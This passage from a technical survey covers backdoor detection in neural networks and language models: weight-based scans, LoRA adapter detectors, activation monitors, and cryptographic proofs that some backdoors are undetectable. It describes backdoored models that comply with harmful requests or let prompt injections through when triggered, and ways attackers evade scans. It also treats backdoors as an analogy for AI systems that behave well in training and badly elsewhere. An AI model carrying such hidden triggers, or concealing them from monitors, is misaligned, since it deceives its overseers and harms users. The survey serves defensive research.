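A classifier trained on labelled models learns whatever separates backdoored models from clean ones, which may be the backdoor or a side effect of how the organisers made the backdoored models, such as training on relabelled examples. Round 13 suggests that this is a real problem. Its hidden test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the labelled ones, and the linear classifier did no better than guessing. The one entry that scored above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

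A smaller experiment is more encouraging. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. They fitted the classifier on one trigger and tested it on the other. With sorted weights the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the classifier had learned something the two backdoors share. But the same code trained both groups, so what they share could still be an artifact of that code.

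A stricter test uses clean models whose training data contains the trigger with correct labels. Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls like these and report that TrojAI included some of these models.

An attacker can also change the weights to hide a backdoor. Reordering the hidden units hid one from Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison, but it would not fool a classifier that sorts the values in each tensor. An attacker who knows about the classifier could change the weights in other ways, and some constructions provably hide a backdoor from anyone with limited computing power.

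### A scan that needs only the suspect model

Karayalçin and colleagues propose a scan for vision transformers that needs no labelled models, reference model or images. It builds on their finding that subtle triggers reach the class token in fairly early layers. The network's last step computes the score of class $i$ as the inner product of a readout vector $c_i$ with the residual stream. A matrix $W_l$ in an early layer writes into the same stream, so each entry of $c_i^\top W_l$ measures how strongly one input of that matrix directly raises the score of class $i$. Recognising a bird normally takes many layers, so strong direct links from an early layer to "bird" are suspicious.

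The scan counts the entries above a threshold $t$ in the first few layers:

$$s_i = \sum_l \sum_k \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|c_i^\top W_l|_k > t\,\bigr]$$

It then compares the highest count with the second highest, in units of the spread among all classes except the top one:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\bigl(\operatorname{std}(\text{other classes}),\, t\bigr)}$$

The maximum prevents division by zero when only one class has entries above the threshold. The method flags a backdoor targeting the top class when $Z$ is above 3.

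Suppose a network has ten classes, and nine of them have counts of 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2. Their standard deviation is 0.94. If the tenth class has a count of 12, then $Z$ = (12 − 3)/0.94, or about 9.6, and the scan flags it. If its count is only 5, $Z$ is 2.1 and the network passes, although that class still has the most direct links.

The scan takes about a minute per model. It easily caught WaNet and BPP, two attacks with subtle triggers, and WaNet's target class stood out for many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA, also subtle, was often borderline, and the scan failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. We would expect the failure on patches if they reach the class token only in later layers, where strong links to a class are normal. Karayalçin and colleagues say the scan is still useful because existing defences for vision transformers look for unusual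 attention and do badly on subtle triggers. Their main results cover only backdoored models, so it is unclear how often the scan would flag a clean one. They also say that an attacker who controls the training could evade the scan fairly easily.

### LoRA adapters

People often share fine-tuned language models as LoRA adapters, which store only the change to each matrix, as a product of two thin matrices: $\Delta W = BA$. The defender therefore gets the difference from the base model without needing to subtract anything. An adapter of rank 16 changes each matrix along at most 16 directions, with sizes given by the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$

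In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload to occupy few of these directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they computed five numbers: $\sigma_1$; the overall size of $\Delta W$; the share $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$; the entropy of all the shares; and the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, which is high when a few are extreme. For example, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a largest share of 0.7, while four equal values give 0.25.

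A logistic regression on these 20 numbers, fitted on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. This held for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters. But the new adapters came from the same sources as the earlier ones and had the same two kinds of trigger, so the result only shows that the detector works on new examples of the attacks it was fitted on. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. Each model family needed its own detector. The best single measure was kurtosis for Llama, the largest share for Qwen and entropy for Gemma, while overall size was the weakest for all three.

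Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, got nearly the opposite result. The adapters turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a filter for prompt injections. With the backdoored adapters, a phrase citing an internet standard made the filter let attacks through. The best statistic was based on size. Lelle divides the norm of each $\Delta W$ by the square root of its number of entries, then takes the standard deviation over all 196 matrices. This separated the two groups perfectly. The 30 backdoored adapters scored between $1.062 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.119 \times 10^{-4}$, and the four clean ones between $1.024 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.052 \times 10^{-4}$.

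The gap between the groups is only about a third as wide as the range of the four clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have fallen into it. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUROC of only 0.65, because the training run's random seed affected it more than the poison did. Thresholds didn't transfer between ranks. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

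Lelle found that most measures of concentration performed close to chance, but the entropy of the changes to the MLP matrices was lower in backdoored adapters, with an AUROC of 0.92. Lelle's rejection of the idea that a backdoor concentrates in a few directions therefore goes a little too far. The two studies also examined different weights. In Lelle's adapters, the MLP matrices grew by 2% to 3% and the attention matrices by about 1%, so a detector that uses only the attention matrices would miss most of the growth.

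The weights that changed most were also not the most important to the attack. The MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream grew less than the other MLP matrices, but replacing its outputs in four layers with those of a clean adapter cut attack success from 73% to 3%. The same replacement for the matrix that grew most had a smaller effect.

### Using the weights to decide what to monitor

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses weight differences to build a monitor. At every token, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each of the main directions $u_i$ of $\Delta W$, which Petrowitsch and colleagues later translated into words. It records the highest and lowest similarity seen in ordinary traffic and flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

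The number of false alarms follows from a symmetry argument. If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one sets a new maximum along a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

The method monitors 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. Real rates can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets several records at once.

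The test models comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes built from pairs of sentences, in the style of the defection probe. These probes separated harmful from harmless requests but, unlike a direction from the weights of layer 4, could not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones.

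This doesn't conflict with Lelle's finding about concentration. In a rank-16 LoRA adapter, the top 20 directions of each matrix include every direction that changed, so the backdoor doesn't have to dominate. But if a triggered input appears in the early traffic, it widens the range treated as normal for later inputs.

### Letting a language model read the weight change

To judge whether a model has a backdoor before using it, someone has to interpret the directions. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to do this. The models tested were fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and the backdoor made them write code that sends web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script listed the tokens that each weight change affected most, and GPT-6 Astra read the list along with a description of what the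 fine-tuning was supposed to change.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the new address, it flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. To address the worry about training habits, Bulut also trained 640 clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only where the task asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of them. The pages rarely listed a word that a model had merely seen in training.

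A false-positive rate of 2.2% is still high for screening a public collection. If one model in a thousand had such a backdoor, there would be about 26 false alarms for each correct one. The reviewer also missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. From the weights alone, it flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only attention matrices and so left half of the page empty.

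A comparison that did run the models, but took little compute, found more backdoors. The base model and the suspect model each processed six ordinary tasks with their correct answers and no trigger, and a script listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned a higher probability than the base model did. Using this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. These backdoors evidently affected predictions on ordinary text, but Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove this trace through training.

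## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

An attacker who knows how a weight scan works can often evade it, and the defender can then look for a better scan. Theoretical computer scientists have proved that, for certain kinds of network, the defender cannot always succeed. Either nobody can reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one, or doing so would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

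### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the standard definitions. They compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model $h$, with a dishonest one, which produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. The key lets an attacker change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives a different answer. A test $A$ receives a model from one of the two procedures and outputs 1 if it judges the model to have a backdoor. Its advantage is

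$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\bigr|$$

Black-box undetectability applies to tests that can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while white-box undetectability applies to tests that receive the whole model, including every weight. The white-box definition covers any detection method based on activations, since anyone with the weights can compute the activations for any input they choose.

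The proofs also differ in how much computing power the test may use. Two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) has a negligible advantage. The models may still differ greatly, as long as finding the difference takes too long. Statistical indistinguishability is stronger, because it also covers tests with unlimited computing power. The total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have. If it is 0.1, a test that flags 5% of clean models can flag at most 15% of backdoored ones, and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

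### Networks that an observer can only query

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on this assumption.

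This remains true for someone who has the weights, so trigger inversion can't work on such a model. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones either. A defender might still be able to tell from the weights that the model has a backdoor, and is therefore unsafe, because this theorem doesn't require the attacker to hide the added machinery.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor, because every network provably has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged whatever the training objective.

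### Networks that an observer can read

The white-box theorems are much narrower, covering only networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. For networks with a cosine activation function, the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of the problems is to estimate the length of its shortest vector. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions.

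The dishonest trainer in these theorems uses the client's data and follows the prescribed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers. A client who audits the data and the training code would find nothing wrong. The client could block the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring a proof that the trainer used them, but this only helps clients who know exactly which procedure they want run.

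The cosine backdoor is hidden in the network, but it gives the attacker no power that others lack. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out how to trigger all the others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that people without the key can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

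*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the network (the white-box setting). The result holds for any training method, provided that the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished network, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its workings are unintelligible. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation that is still far from practical. The paper extends the approach to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in text. The requirement that honest models be obfuscated matters because a buyer today would have good reason to distrust an obfuscated network.

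### A direction that exists but is infeasible to find

The other white-box theorem of 2022 covers one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU activations and depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). In this statistical problem, a direction can be present in the data but computationally infeasible to find.

Suppose we have $n$ samples, each a list of $d$ numbers. Either all the numbers are independent noise with variance 1, or the samples vary slightly more along one hidden direction $v$, so that their covariance is

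$$I + \theta\, v v^\top$$

Only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $v$ are nonzero, and their signs are mixed. The task is to determine whether a hidden direction exists.

If we have a million samples of a million numbers each, with $k$ = 5,000 and $\theta$ = 0.8, the variance along $v$ is 1.8. The obvious method, finding the direction along which the samples vary most, as spectral signatures do, fails here. With as many dimensions as samples, some direction in pure noise will appear to have a variance of about $(1 + \sqrt{d/n})^2 = 4$ by chance, so the hidden direction doesn't stand out.

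Someone who knew which 5,000 entries to examine would see it at once. In noise, the largest variance within those entries would be only about $(1 + \sqrt{k/n})^2 = 1.15$, well below 1.8. A computer with unlimited time could find it by trying every set of 5,000 entries, because even across that many sets, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a variance of 1.8. But the number of sets has more than 13,000 digits, so no real computer could try them all.

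No known efficient method works reliably in this range. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work by Berthet and Rigollet that links sparse PCA to the planted clique problem, the task of detecting a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. Many researchers have looked for an efficient solution to that problem without finding one. This suggests the problem is hard but doesn't prove it, so the theorem about ReLU networks depends on an unproven assumption.

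The same reasoning explains why the spectral detectors of Tran, Hayase and their colleagues cannot find these backdoors. If these detectors could, they would also solve a problem for which no efficient method is known.

### Weights that are nearly identical

For the networks covered by Bogdanov and colleagues, unlimited computing power hardly helps the defender. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

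- The first layer is a random matrix with bell-curve entries, which training leaves unchanged. It compresses $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number, $m$.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances: a small change in their input cannot cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

For any efficient way of training such networks, there is a backdoored version that produces nearly the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two, counting every weight, is

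$$\tilde O\bigl(\sqrt{m/n}\bigr)$$

where the tilde means that the formula omits logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to 10,000, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1. The bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test of the overall size of the first layer's weights achieves an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. So these backdoors are detectable to a small degree, and less so the more the first layer compresses.

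The backdoor is also weaker than those in the rest of the literature. The key lets the attacker find colliding inputs, meaning that for any input, it yields a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Someone might use this to alter a picture while barely changing the network's output. But the key doesn't let the attacker choose the output, so it couldn't make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

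The theorem's proof that the weights are nearly identical uses only probability and needs no unproved assumption. Its other claim, that nobody else can efficiently find comparable collisions, depends on the cryptographic assumption that lattice problems are hard. If someone solved those problems efficiently, the attacker would lose the exclusive advantage, but the weights would be just as hard to tell apart.

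Finding a collision would not expose the attacker either, because the two kinds of model are so similar that clean networks of this type must nearly always contain colliding inputs too. The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one mainly in knowing where some of them are. In this extreme case the "backdoor" is hardly a property of the network, and it is unclear what a detector should look for.

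Few networks in use meet the constraints. Language models learn their first layer, which breaks the first constraint. Ordinary image classifiers break the second because they end by compressing many activations to a few class scores, so for their demonstration the team built a network that turns pictures of clothing into vectors. It compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and $\sqrt{256/784}$ is 0.57, so the bound guarantees little at that size. The team leaves a precise estimate for such cases to future work. According to their survey of related research, others used sparse PCA in 2026 to extend computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers.

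### What the theorems don't cover

All these theorems describe an observer who examines a model before anyone has used the trigger. A triggered input still has to change the activations, so a monitor that checks each input as it arrives might detect it, and the 2022 theorems do not rule this out.

The proofs also assume an attacker with unusual control, who can choose the network's random numbers or rewrite its code. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, since spectral methods have found traces of it. The theorems show that no detector can work on every network, but not that backdoors planted by poisoning or fine-tuning are hidden this well. The many successful detections of such backdoors suggest that they usually aren't.

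### When a defender can catch the trigger in use

Because of the 2022 theorems, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied detection at the moment of use. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
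3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look exactly alike.

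With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Bigr)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If it is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in 100 million, the defender wins almost every time. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, the formula may promise nothing better than guessing.

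The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. At least 80% of the time, the sample contains no input on which the attacker changed the function's output. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

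Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to defend against in this game, whereas in the theorem of Tran and colleagues, rarer poison had to lie further from the clean data to be detected. An attacker who changes the outputs on very few inputs has to choose a strange function, and relearning it removes the strangeness. But large neural networks are very flexible, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare backdoors, and the general strategy takes exponential time.

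Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. They also proved that if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for logic circuits of polynomial size, which can express nearly any practical program. So the trigger can stay hidden even while it is in use, at least in a deliberately obfuscated program.

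Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to isolate them with many tests. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one ordinary input in a million reaches a leaf at least that deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and raise an alarm if the path is too long.

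This defence examines how the function computes its answer, as activation monitors do. As a warning about such methods, the paper includes a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input. Every gate in the formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. Whether a trigger looks anomalous can therefore depend on how a network organises its computation, even without any cryptography.

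Christiano and colleagues see backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They say the analogy is imperfect because nothing would make the cue for the bad behaviour random, and because relearning is a doubtful remedy if ordinary learning produced the problem. However, the system's developers would have its whole training history, unlike the defender in the game.

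### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to protect against a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest approach is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which can cancel the effect of a trigger smaller than the alterations. But an attacker who knows about this defense can corrupt the model's answers on everything near the input of interest.

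*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs far from the one in question. The method assumes that the true answers follow a simple pattern and that the suspect model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. It assumes nothing else about the model, so it works even against backdoors that are provably undetectable.

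If the true answers are close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the correct answer for a suspicious input without using the model's own answer there. The defender draws two random points on a line through the input. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the model probably answers correctly there. If the points lie at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from the input and the model's answers are 4.7 and 5.0, extrapolating to distance 0 gives 10 × 4.7 − 9 × 5.0 = 2.0. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median.

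This method can amplify the model's errors. If each of those two answers is off by 0.01, the result could be off by 0.19. The error can grow with the number of dimensions $n$, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from the input and at similar distances. To guarantee a result within $\delta$, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 100 dimensions, errors of 0.001 can grow to 2. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

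The team also proved results for polynomials and for some functions of yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For these functions of yes/no inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model faster than any known method could learn one from labelled examples alone. All the theorems require the distribution of inputs to be known, and most require it to be uniform. Photographs and prompts do not follow such distributions, and there is no reason to think the correct label for a traffic sign is close to a linear function of its pixels.
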